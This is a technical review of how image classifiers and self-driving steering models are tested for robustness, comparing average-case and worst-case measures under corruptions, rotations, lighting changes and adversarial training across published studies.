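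The typical noise length (39) is so much larger than the distance to the nearest error (0.23) because the images have so many dimensions. Almost all of the noise lies in directions that make no difference, while an attacker moves the image only in the direction that does. Ford and colleagues note that in three dimensions the typical noise length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

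A rotation has a single parameter, the angle. Suppose the angles follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10°, and a steering model fails above some angle that 1% of draws exceed. That angle is 23.3°, more than twice the size of a typical rotation. The average failure rate gives no reason to expect a failure at a tenth of a degree. The same applies to a rain level from light to heavy. (If an attacker could place every raindrop separately, there would be thousands of parameters again, and a harmful pattern might be very close to a harmless one.)

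The argument therefore applies well to pixel noise but barely to most metamorphic tests of steering models. For those tests, the tester has to search for the worst setting directly, which is feasible with one to three parameters, as in the rotation and translation attacks discussed in the next section.

### Training against attacks helps with noise and hurts in fog

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested whether training a model to resist attacks also helps it cope with ordinary corruptions, as it should if the two kinds of robustness were one property. Using a subset of ImageNet with five classes of animal, they trained one ordinary network, four networks on adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors), and one on ten common perturbations. Their robustness score is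 a network's accuracy on perturbed images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

| Score under | Ordinary network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

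Training on common perturbations raised the network's mean score to 0.97 but did not make it more robust to attacks. Under a simple attack that used the network's gradients, it scored 0.02, the same as the ordinary network.

Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. That seems right for training on common perturbations, but it doesn't quite fit the table's results for adversarial training, which had large effects on individual perturbations that happened to cancel out in the mean. Adversarial training would have looked helpful if the list had included more noise and blur, and harmful if it had included more lighting changes.

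Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image can be split into coarse patterns, such as a gradual change from dark to light, and fine ones, such as grain. Noise mostly adds fine patterns and blur removes them, whereas fog and contrast loss mostly affect coarse ones. Training on noise or attacks teaches a network to rely less on fine patterns and more on the coarse ones that fog disturbs.

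On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with 32 × 32 pixel images, adversarial training raised mean accuracy over 15 corruptions from 77% to 81% but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108 (the ordinary network is the baseline). The two averages come from the same test results but rank the two models in opposite order.

The disagreement comes from two corruptions, fog and brightness. Adversarial training raised the error rate from 10.0% to 27.4% in fog and from 5.1% to 13.0% under brightness changes. These increases are modest in percentage points, but the error more than doubled in each case, and the mCE averages ratios. Without fog and brightness, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 84 instead of 108.

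Training on noise that statistically resembles a disturbance doesn't guarantee protection against it either. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Training instead with AutoAugment, a varied mix of image transformations, with brightness and contrast removed, raised mean accuracy to 86% and improved the mCE to 64.

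Average-case and worst-case robustness can even move in opposite directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks so that individual units responded less selectively to single classes. Mean accuracy on a small version of ImageNet-C rose from 13.5% to 17%, but robustness to attacks fell. A good average-case score for a steering model is therefore weak evidence about its worst case, and improving one kind of robustness may reduce the other.

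### Artificial damage and real photographs

These corruptions are all artificial. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to such corruptions carries over to differences between real, unmodified photographs.

More accurate models usually do better on any new set of photographs, so Taori and colleagues corrected for this. They used 78 models without special robustness training to predict accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new set minus its predicted accuracy. They then compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, with two common measures of synthetic robustness. The correlation was 0.24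 for average accuracy under corruptions and −0.05 for the average accuracy drop under attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models.

This counts against the general claim that ImageNet-C measures real-world robustness, but its implications for fog are less clear. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object rather than images of bad weather, so a model could get better at handling fog without improving on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues also found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than other corruptions did, though training on them did not substantially improve those results.

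Video, which is what a car's camera produces, was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring frames that look almost identical to a person and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each group. Adversarially trained models exceeded their expected accuracy on these frames by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one video set and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had also made them less accurate overall, so their accuracy on the worst frames was still lower than that of ordinary versions of the same ResNet-50 network, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

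### Driving benchmarks and combined disturbances

Researchers soon built similar benchmarks for driving, mostly to test whether a model can find cars and pedestrians rather than whether it steers correctly. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) includes a corrupted version of the Cityscapes street-scene dataset and software that can corrupt any image.

Later benchmarks added LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested eight detectors on 1,122,150 examples, made by applying 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts camera and LiDAR data from the nuScenes driving dataset at several severities, to test systems that use both sensors. These benchmarks are more relevant to driving than pictures of animals are, but a detector's score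 can't replace a steering model's violation rate, because missing a pedestrian and choosing a wrong steering angle are different failures.

Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, although a car can encounter fog, low light and a dirty lens together. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) treat such combinations as metamorphic tests and measure the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly at each combination of severities. Three perturbations with six levels each, including "off", give 216 combinations, and this count grows exponentially with the number of perturbations.

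If perturbations acted independently, one could estimate a model's score under a combination of them by multiplying its scores under each one. In an example from Arif and colleagues, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 combine to 0.504. But even when the perturbations don't interact, multiplying counts the model's ordinary errors several times. A model with 95% accuracy on clean images, tested under three perturbations that have no effect, would have a predicted score of 86% and a true score of 95%.

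Arif and colleagues run all tests with one or two perturbations and, without assuming independence, train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the rest. On five image and language classification tasks, this method estimated aggregate robustness under three and four perturbations with an error below 7% and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. That error is for an average over combinations. The prediction for the most harmful combination, which a worst-case measure depends on, could be much further off.

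### Are equal weights typical of anything a car meets?

ImageNet-C's list of corruptions is probably a poor match for driving. Elastic stretching of small image regions has no obvious counterpart on the road, and the main list contains no rain. Laugros and colleagues object that it also lacks rotation, translation and objects that block the view, while noise and blur make up seven of its 15 corruptions. They found that a network trained on one kind of noise became robust to the other kinds too, and likewise for blur, so nearly half of the mean corruption error (mCE) measures only robustness to noise and robustness to blur.

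Giving all severities equal weight also treats the heaviest fog as being as common as a light haze. Combining perturbations makes the problem worse. In the grid of 216 combinations, 125 (58%) include all three perturbations, and only one is the clean image. An equal-weight average over this grid would therefore mostly reflect performance under all three perturbations at once.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The accuracies below come from the CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues:

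| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions, equal weights | 77% | 81% |
| Snow, fog and brightness only | 90% | 81% |
| Clean images | 96% | 87% |

Adversarial training gives a better average over all 15 corruption types because it helps with noise, some of the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. It does nine points worse on the three outdoor conditions, and it also does worse on clean images, which a corruption average leaves out. If corrupted images were spread evenly over the 15 types, they would have to make up more than 71% of all inputs for the adversarially trained network to do better overall.

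## Worst-case rotations, translations and lighting

Rotating and shifting a photograph takes only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so a tester can try a dense set of combinations and keep the most harmful one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measuring average-case and worst-case accuracy for the same models over the same range of settings.

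### Three searches over one range

The range covers rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which for ImageNet means 24 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues chose it so that a person would still see much the same picture. They searched it in three ways:

- Grid search tries 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings, and looks for one that makes the classifier err.
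- Worst-of-10 draws ten random settings for each image and keeps the most harmful.
- Gradient search starts at a random setting and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is.

The results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| Setting applied to each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 63.39% |
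| Gradient search | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 31.42% |

A random disturbance lowers accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and the worst disturbance on the grid lowers it by 44.5. The worst of ten random disturbances causes a drop about halfway between these two figures, with less than a seventieth of the tests the grid requires.

Lost image content doesn't explain the drop. A shifted photograph loses a strip along one edge, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. With the border, grid accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.38%.

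The grid also has gaps, since its angles are 2° apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used a grid of the same size on small images and checked some of the results with 7,500 settings. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 7,500 settings, so 775 seem to come close to the true worst case for images of that size.

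### Why following the gradient fails

The gradient search lowered accuracy barely more than a single random draw did. It did not lower the accuracy of a network trained with random rotations and shifts, which was 65.96% on unchanged images and 66.05% after the search. This is surprising because gradient search is the standard, reliable way to find harmful changes to individual pixels.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images to see what went wrong. The plots show many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest to its starting point and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having only three parameters makes the problem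 worse, because a search that can change thousands of pixels can usually find another way up.

The harmful angles for an image are also scattered. A classifier can fail at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond it, so a test that uses a list of angles like DeepTest's could easily miss failures between them. A tester who used only gradient search to find the worst rotation could report a "worst-case" figure that is little more than an average-case one.

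### Some images fail far more often than others

Under the random settings, the error rate on ImageNet images was 36.61%. If every image were equally likely to be misclassified, the probability of classifying an image correctly in all ten random draws would be 0.6339^10, so worst-of-10 accuracy would be about 1%. The measured worst-of-10 accuracy was 47.83%, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the images.

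Part of the reason is that the network mislabels 24% of the images before anyone rotates them, and most of these probably stay wrong at most settings. It labels another 31.4% correctly at all 775 settings. It labels the remaining 44.5% correctly before rotation but mislabels them at one or more settings.

The failing share also varies within this last group. If we assume, as an approximation, that the images in the first group fail at every setting, the images in the last group fail at 28% of settings on average. If each of them failed at exactly that share, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 33%, well below the measured 47.83%, so many of them must fail at only a few settings. About 16% of all images have a harmful setting on the grid that ten random draws typically miss. Engstrom and colleagues' own count also shows that most images have few harmful settings, but a substantial minority fail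 at 20% or more of all settings.

The degree of concentration differs between datasets, as their results for ordinary networks show:

| Dataset | One random setting | Worst-of-10 if all images were equally vulnerable | Worst-of-10, measured | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.23% | 55% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.93% | 0.7% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 63.39% | 1% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

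The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks differ by no more than 2.5 points on random settings but by almost 29 points on the grid. On MNIST, a random setting causes an error 6% of the time, but 74% of the digits have at least one setting that causes an error.

### Training for the average and training for the worst

Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on transformed images. In one version, every training image got a random rotation and shift from the range. In the other, the network processed ten random versions of each image and learned only from the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. On ImageNet the results were:

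| Training | Unchanged images | One random setting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random settings | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Training on random settings raised average-case accuracy by 5.2 points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Training on the worst of ten settings improved all three figures. It also gave higher accuracy on random settings than random training did, even though random training was meant to prepare the network for them.

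ImageNet may be an unusually hard case, though. On CIFAR-10, training on random settings raised grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%, and worst-of-10 training raised it to 69.17%. Training on random settings can therefore improve the average-case score while improving the worst case a lot or hardly at all, so the tester has to measure both.

Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty for differences between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images. The penalty in effect trains the network to satisfy a metamorphic relation. It raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.17% to 77.47%, averaged over five training runs. With the penalty, even training on a single random setting per image gave 73.50%, more than worst-of-10 training without it.

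Gradient search was also useful for training. With one form of the penalty, training on settings found by a short gradient search gave 77.80% grid accuracy, compared with 75.9% for worst-of-10. This may be because training examples only have to be harder than usual, while measuring worst-case accuracy requires finding the hardest setting.

### Two measures can rank models differently

One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested had trained to resist small pixel changes.

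| Network | One random setting | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| Trained against pixel attacks | 58.33% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

The ordinary network does better on random settings and slightly better on worst-of-10, but worse on the full grid, so the choice of measure determines which network looks more robust.

The margins are small, and I wouldn't read them as evidence that pixel training helps against rotations. Yang and colleagues measured a grid accuracy of 9.52% for another ordinary network on CIFAR-10, so changing the network can matter more than the three-point difference in the table. On MNIST, the pixel-trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one on both measures, at 88.02% against 94.23% on random settings and 1.20% against 26.02% on the grid.

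### Checking every distinct image

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, extended the exhaustive approach to steering models. Their tool, VeriVis, eliminates the gaps between grid points. An angle can take infinitely many values, but a digital image's pixels sit at whole-number positions, so many nearby angles produce exactly the same picture. VeriVis therefore only has to test one angle for each distinct picture.

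To find these angles, it follows each pixel along its circular path as the image turns. The pixel's rounded position changes only when the path crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. The angles at which this happens for any pixel divide the range into intervals, and within an interval nothing changes. For a 100 × 100 image there are at most 8,370 distinct rotations between −2° and 2°. Brightness is simpler: adding a constant of up to 100 to every pixel, or subtracting it, gives about 200 distinct images. (The method relies on rounding. Software that blends neighbouring pixels, as Engstrom and colleagues' did, would produce many more distinct images.)

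A model passes on an image if its steering angle stays within a tolerance t of its original angle for every allowed setting, which means p(x) = 0 in the earlier notation. A pass is a proof for that image and that range, unlike a search that finds no failure.

Pei and colleagues tested Rambo, one of the models in DeepTest, and three open-source versions of NVIDIA's design, which they call Dave. They set t = 0.1 and used ten images per transformation. They report the average number of violations per image; dividing it by the largest possible number of distinct settings gives approximate failing shares:

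| Model | Brightness ±100 | Contrast × 0.5 to 2 | Rotation ±2° | Shift ±10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 45% | 37% | 7% | 6% |
| Dave-orig | 18% | 35% | 14% | 27% |
| Dave-norminit | 40% | 57% | 21% | 11% |
| Dave-dropout | 28% | 18% | 4% | 31% |

Some of the individual errors were large. One change of brightness moved Rambo's output from almost straight ahead to 25° right.

Rambo is the worst of the four on brightness and the best on shifts. Its advantage on shifts comes partly from its larger images, because ten pixels are 10% of the width of the Dave models' images but only about 4% of Rambo's. As with DeepTest's translations, some of the violations may be sensible corrections.

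DeepTest listed 49 violations for Rambo across all seven simple transformations and its entire set of test images, while VeriVis found an average of 90 per image for brightness alone. Several differences in design contribute to this gap. VeriVis darkens images as well as brightening them, and it does not filter out harmful settings. Its tolerance, t, may also be tighter. Pei and colleagues give no unit for t, but 0.1 would be 5.7° if it is in radians and 2.5° if it is on DeepTest's scale. DeepTest's limit for Rambo was 2.8° or 12.5°.

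VeriVis tests every setting, but the published steering figures are averages. They show how many settings fail on a typical image, but not how many images have at least one failure. Pei and colleagues do report worst-case figures for MobileNet, an image classifier. They applied four transformations, each with only three or four settings, to 100,000 photographs. Depending on the transformation, between 28.5% and 34.6% of the photographs kept their label at every setting. The network's ordinary accuracy on these photographs was 70.7%.

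Computing a similar figure for Rambo would have been practical for some transformations. Checking all brightness settings took 1.6 seconds per image on a laptop, so the 5,614 images in Udacity's test set would take about two and a half hours. Rotation took 242 seconds per image, or about 16 days for the whole set.

Pei and colleagues also compared VeriVis with a gradient search over brightness, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. That ratio counts every violation, but a worst-case rate counts an image as failed if it has at least one. If an image fails at 65 brightness levels and gradient search finds one of them, both methods correctly count the image as failed. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many vulnerable images gradient search would miss.

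In the blur example that Pei and colleagues plot, the classifier always fails once the blur exceeds a certain strength. They found no such pattern with brightness, where harmful levels alternate with harmless ones. Testing a short list of severities may therefore be enough for transformations like blur, but it can easily miss failures for ones like brightness.

### One bad light for every image

Lighting has more than three parameters if a tester allows several changes at once. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) applied sequences of five changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. There are about 250 billion possible sequences, far too many for grid search.

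They used two searches that need no gradients. Random search tries random sequences and keeps the most harmful. Evolutionary search starts with ten random sequences, then repeatedly selects mostly the more harmful ones, recombines their parts and replaces some steps at random.

One of their tests used a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Its accuracy was 86.2% on unchanged images, 45.8% under the worst sequence from random search and 31.1% under the worst from evolutionary search. Evolutionary search had about three times as many tries, so the gap between the last two figures overstates its advantage over random search. Some of the altered scenes resemble dawn or dusk, and the network did poorly on those too.

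Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, Volpi and Murino looked for a single sequence to apply to all images. In the earlier table of 100 images and ten settings, this is like picking the column with the most violations. That column's failure rate always lies between the average and the worst case. If 20 images all fail at the same two settings, it is 20%, equal to the worst case. If the same 40 violations are spread evenly over the ten columns, it is 4%, equal to the average. Testing one setting on all images may be more natural for weather, because a low sun affects every image on a stretch of road from the same angle.

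Training on random sequences raised accuracy from 31.1% to 81.1% under the worst sequence that evolutionary search found. Training on sequences from the searches raised it only slightly more, to between 82.2% and 82.4%. On the ImageNet rotations, by contrast, random training barely changed worst-case accuracy. But the evolutionary searches tried only a few hundred to about 1,500 of the possible sequences, on 30 test images, so a more thorough search might reveal a larger difference between the training methods.

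### Training steering models on the most harmful severity

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, applied worst-case training to steering, mainly with NVIDIA's network design. They used nine basic perturbations, each at several severities: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

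Their training repeats three steps:

1. For each perturbation, measure the model's accuracy at every severity and pick the severity with the lowest accuracy.
2. Combine the nine resulting sets of images with the unchanged ones.
3. Train the model on all of them for a while, then go back to step 1.

A final stage trains on unchanged images only and stops if overall accuracy begins to fall. The method needs no gradient with respect to severity, which is convenient for perturbations such as lens distortion. Like Volpi and Murino, Shen and colleagues choose the severity for a whole dataset, so it may not be the worst one for a particular image.

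Each model's score is its mean accuracy, the share of images with a steering error below a threshold, averaged over six thresholds from 1.5 to 75. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one threshold, although the choice of the six still matters. The table gives average gains on the SullyChen dataset over a model trained only on unchanged images. "Unseen" perturbations include snow, frost and fog from ImageNet-C.

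| Training | Unchanged | Single perturbations | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All severities together | −0.44 | 19.97 | 11.97 | 7.92 |
| MaxUp: only the worst of all altered versions | −7.79 | 12.83 | 16.01 | 5.54 |
| Worst severity of each perturbation | 0.93 | 20.74 | 17.74 | 9.06 |
| The same, with an extra network branch | 2.12 | 23.92 | 22.12 | 13.81 |

The last row is the full method, which has an extra branch that processes the coarse and fine patterns in an image separately. A fair test of worst-severity training has to leave that branch out. Without it, picking the worst severity gains less than one point over using all severities when perturbations occur singly, and almost six points when they occur together. MaxUp, which concentrates on the single worst version, does badly on unchanged images. Shen and colleagues suggest that its training images vary too little.

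All of these gains are averages over test conditions. Shen and colleagues also report the largest gain in any one condition, up to 97% on a dataset from Audi, but the condition in which training helped most may not be the one in which the trained model does worst. So their experiments show that training on harmful severities improves average-case robustness, but not how much it improves the worst case.

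Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues continued this research in *AutoJoin* (2022) with a training method for steering models that also avoids gradients with respect to the perturbation. Part of the network, a denoising autoencoder, learns to reconstruct clean images from damaged ones. They tested the method on more than five million images.

### How much roll does a car's camera meet?

A camera fixed behind a windscreen would not record the road tilted by 30° except in an accident, so it is fair to object that a failure at that angle is irrelevant to driving. Engstrom and colleagues chose a range of rotations within which people can still recognise the images. That criterion makes sense for holiday photographs but not for a mounted camera.

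The objection applies more to the range of settings than to worst-case testing itself. A worst-case rate does not account for how rare a setting is, so a search over a range that includes impossible settings will count failures at those settings.

Good results over too wide a range are still useful, because a model that passes at every angle up to 30° also passes at every angle up to 3°. Likewise, the 31.42% of ImageNet images that passed across the whole grid would pass on any smaller part of it. But an image that fails at 28° may be safe within 3°, so bad results call for another test over a narrower range.

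Models can still fail when the transformations are limited to a narrower range. When Engstrom and colleagues only shifted the ImageNet photographs, without rotating them, grid search reduced accuracy from 75.96% to 60.42%. Pei and colleagues rotated images by at most 2° in most of their experiments on steering models, roughly what a slightly loose camera mount might produce, and found violations in all four models.

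Pei and colleagues also widened the range for Dave-orig from 2° to 3° either way. The average number of violations per image rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. If the distinct pictures are spread about evenly over the angles, the wider range contained 50% more of them, and roughly 53% of the added ones failed, compared with 16% of those within 2°. So one degree can matter a great deal, and which of the two figures is relevant depends on how far real cameras tilt.

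A tester can record the mildest setting at which each image fails, rather than commit to one range. Engstrom and colleagues mention earlier work by Fawzi and Frossard that measured classifiers in a similar way, by the smallest transformation that fools them. For rotation, the share of images whose smallest harmful angle is below 1° is the worst-case failure rate for rotations below 1°, and the same holds for 2°, 3° and so on. Readers can then look up the rate for the range that fits their vehicle.

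For steering, the metamorphic relation must also hold throughout the range, which is doubtful for sideways shifts. Volpi and Murino acknowledge a similar weakness in their search. It has no built-in check that an altered image still shows the same content, so they rely on choosing the transformations carefully.

False alarms from mistaken relations inflate a worst-case failure rate more than an average one. Suppose that 2% of tests are false alarms, scattered at random over ten settings per image. They would add at most two percentage points to the average failure rate, but about 18% of images would have at least one false alarm and so count as failures in the worst case. With 775 settings, nearly every image would. In practice, false alarms probably cluster at the harshest settings, so they would affect fewer images, but a worst-case search is also most likely to pick those settings.

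## Measures between the average and the worst case

In a worst-case failure rate, an image that fails at one of 775 settings counts the same as one that fails at all 775. Rare but severe failures barely change an average-case rate. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that most people want a measure between the two, and they treat the two rates as ends of one scale.

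### Averages that favour large errors

Their measure is the q-norm of a model's loss over random perturbations of an image:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q)

The q-norm raises each loss to the power q, averages the results, and takes the q-th root, which restores the original units. At q = 1 it is the ordinary mean. A higher q gives large losses more weight, and as q grows, the q-norm tends to the largest loss.

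Steering errors in degrees can serve as the loss. Suppose a model is off by 1° at eight of ten settings and by 15° at the other two. The q-norm is 3.8° at q = 1, 6.8° at q = 2 and 12.8° at q = 10, and it approaches 15° from there. (With q = 2 it is the root mean squared error, so the Udacity competition's score, an RMSE over images, already gave large errors extra weight.)

For violations, the loss is 1 if the model breaks the relation and 0 otherwise, so the q-norm of an image is p(x)^(1/q). In the example of 100 images, 20 of which have p(x) = 0.2, the mean q-norm is 4% at q = 1. At q = 10, each of those 20 images has a q-norm of 0.2^0.1, or 0.851, and the mean is 17.0%. As q increases, the mean approaches the worst-case rate of 20%.

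The q-norm is hard to interpret when applied to violations. An image that fails at one setting in a thousand scores 0.50 at q = 10, although ten random draws would include a failing setting only 1% of the time. The q-norm makes more sense for steering angles, where the size of an error matters.

Rice and colleagues evaluated image classifiers using the networks' training loss. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks under random changes of up to 0.03 to each pixel value. The last column shows the loss under an attack within the same range.

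| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Against attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Of the three networks, the one trained on noise is best at q = 10 and the one trained against attacks is best at q = 100. A tester choosing between them would need a reason to prefer one q over another. Robey and colleagues object that q is difficult to choose because it has no clear relationship to how a model behaves.

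Large values of q are also hard to measure, because rare perturbations dominate the result. For the ordinary network, 500 random perturbations per image gave an estimate of 1.216 at q = 1,000, far below the 4.991 in the table. With q that high, this estimate is almost equal to the largest of the 500 losses. Rice and colleagues got the higher value with path sampling, which starts with ordinary random perturbations, gradually shifts towards those with higher losses, and takes the geometric mean of all the losses along the way.

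The gap was smaller when Rice and colleagues tested transformations with few parameters, namely rotations of up to 10° with small changes of scale, crops and mirror images. At q = 1,000, plain sampling gave a q-norm of 3.865 and path sampling gave 4.889, while the largest losses they found averaged 5.625. At q = 10, the q-norm was already 44% of that maximum, compared with 5% of the attack loss for pixel changes. This fits Ford and colleagues' argument that harmful settings tend to occupy a larger share of a range with only a few parameters.

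### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey and colleagues set a tolerance ρ (rho) instead. An image x counts as robust if p(x), the share of perturbations that make the model fail on it, is at most ρ. The failure rate is the share of images with p(x) > ρ. In the example, the 20 vulnerable images all fail at ρ = 5%, so the rate is 20%. At ρ = 25% they all pass, and the rate is 0%.

The next table applies both measures to the three ways in which 40 violations can fall on 100 images with ten settings each.

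| How the 40 violations fall | Average | q = 10 | ρ = 5% | ρ = 15% | ρ = 25% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images fail at all ten settings | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 images fail at two settings each | 4% | 17.0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40 images fail at one setting each | 4% | 31.8% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The model in the last row looks the worst at ρ = 5% and the best at ρ = 15%. Its rate at ρ = 15% is below its average, so this measure doesn't always lie between the average and the worst case.

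Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst part of the settings. If an image fails at two of ten settings, the worst five settings include both failures, so the image scores 0.4 and the 20 such images give a rate of 8%. The rate would be 4% over all ten settings and 20% over the worst two. Robey and colleagues use this measure for training because gradient methods can minimise it, whereas a measure with a cut-off at ρ is difficult to minimise this way.

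They tested their training method on CIFAR-10 with random changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly, or robustly at the stated ρ. The second network performed best under attack.

| Training | Unchanged | Random changes | ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
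| Against attacks | 84.83% | 84.69% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| For robustness to most changes | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The third network withstands at least 99% of random changes on 88.55% of the images, but it withstands an attack on only 0.71% of all images. So for at least 87.8% of the images, a harmful change exists within the allowed range even though no more than 1% of random changes cause a failure. Of the first two networks, the one with ordinary training scores slightly higher at ρ = 5% but almost four points lower at ρ = 1%.

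Robey and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers on a simple two-class problem, requiring robustness to all perturbations raises the error rate by an amount that doesn't vanish as the number of dimensions d grows. If the classifier may fail on any fixed share of perturbations, however small, the increase shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Pixel noise has thousands of dimensions, so ignoring 1% of perturbations makes the task much easier.

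A rotation has only one parameter, its angle. If the angles are spread evenly between −30° and 30°, a tolerance of 1% allows failures over a total of 0.6°. On the 775-setting grid of Engstrom and colleagues, it allows failures at seven settings. For metamorphic tests with few parameters, a small tolerance ρ therefore gives a rate much closer to the worst case than it does for pixel noise, unless the failures occur only in a very small part of the range.

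### One name for different measures

The term "probabilistic robustness" can also refer to an average. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed a version for networks with numerical outputs. This version would suit models that predict steering angles. If two random inputs lie within a distance δ of each other, then with probability at least 1 − ε, their outputs must differ by no more than k times the distance between the inputs. The allowed difference in angle therefore shrinks as the images become more similar, whereas most metamorphic relations use one fixed tolerance.

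Their ε limits the violation rate over all pairs of inputs, so it doesn't matter whether the violations fall on a few images or on many. All three models in the example would pass at ε = 5%. Robey and colleagues' ρ, by contrast, applies to each image separately.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares 13 training methods, using 229 models and seven datasets. Its basic definition of probabilistic robustness is the chance that a prediction stays correct when the image is randomly perturbed, or 1 − p(x) in the notation used here. Training against attacks usually improved this score more than methods designed to improve it did, but those methods kept higher accuracy on unchanged images.

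That result differs from the CIFAR-10 table above, in which the network trained for robustness to most changes beats the attack-trained one on random changes and at every ρ. PRBench covers many more models and methods, so it is probably the better guide to what usually happens. But its models are all image classifiers, and Laugros and colleagues found that training against attacks made networks less robust to changes in brightness and contrast.

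### How many draws does a small failing share take?

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to draw n random settings and count the failures. If none of them fails, p(x) may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n randomly drawn settings produce no violation, the failing share p(x) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten such settings only show that p(x) is below 26%, the exact bound for n = 10. This bound doesn't apply to DeepTest's ten settings per transformation, because Tian and colleagues spaced them evenly instead of drawing them at random.

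To show that an image meets a tolerance of 1%, a tester needs 299 draws without a failure. Testing all 5,614 images in Udacity's test set this way requires 1.7 million runs of the model. At 8 milliseconds per run, about the speed at which Pei and colleagues checked brightness settings on a laptop, the whole test takes less than four hours. Testing to a tolerance of one in 100,000 would take about five months.

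The confidence level also applies to each image separately. If every image had a failing share of exactly 1%, about 280 of the 5,614 images would still show no failures in 299 draws.

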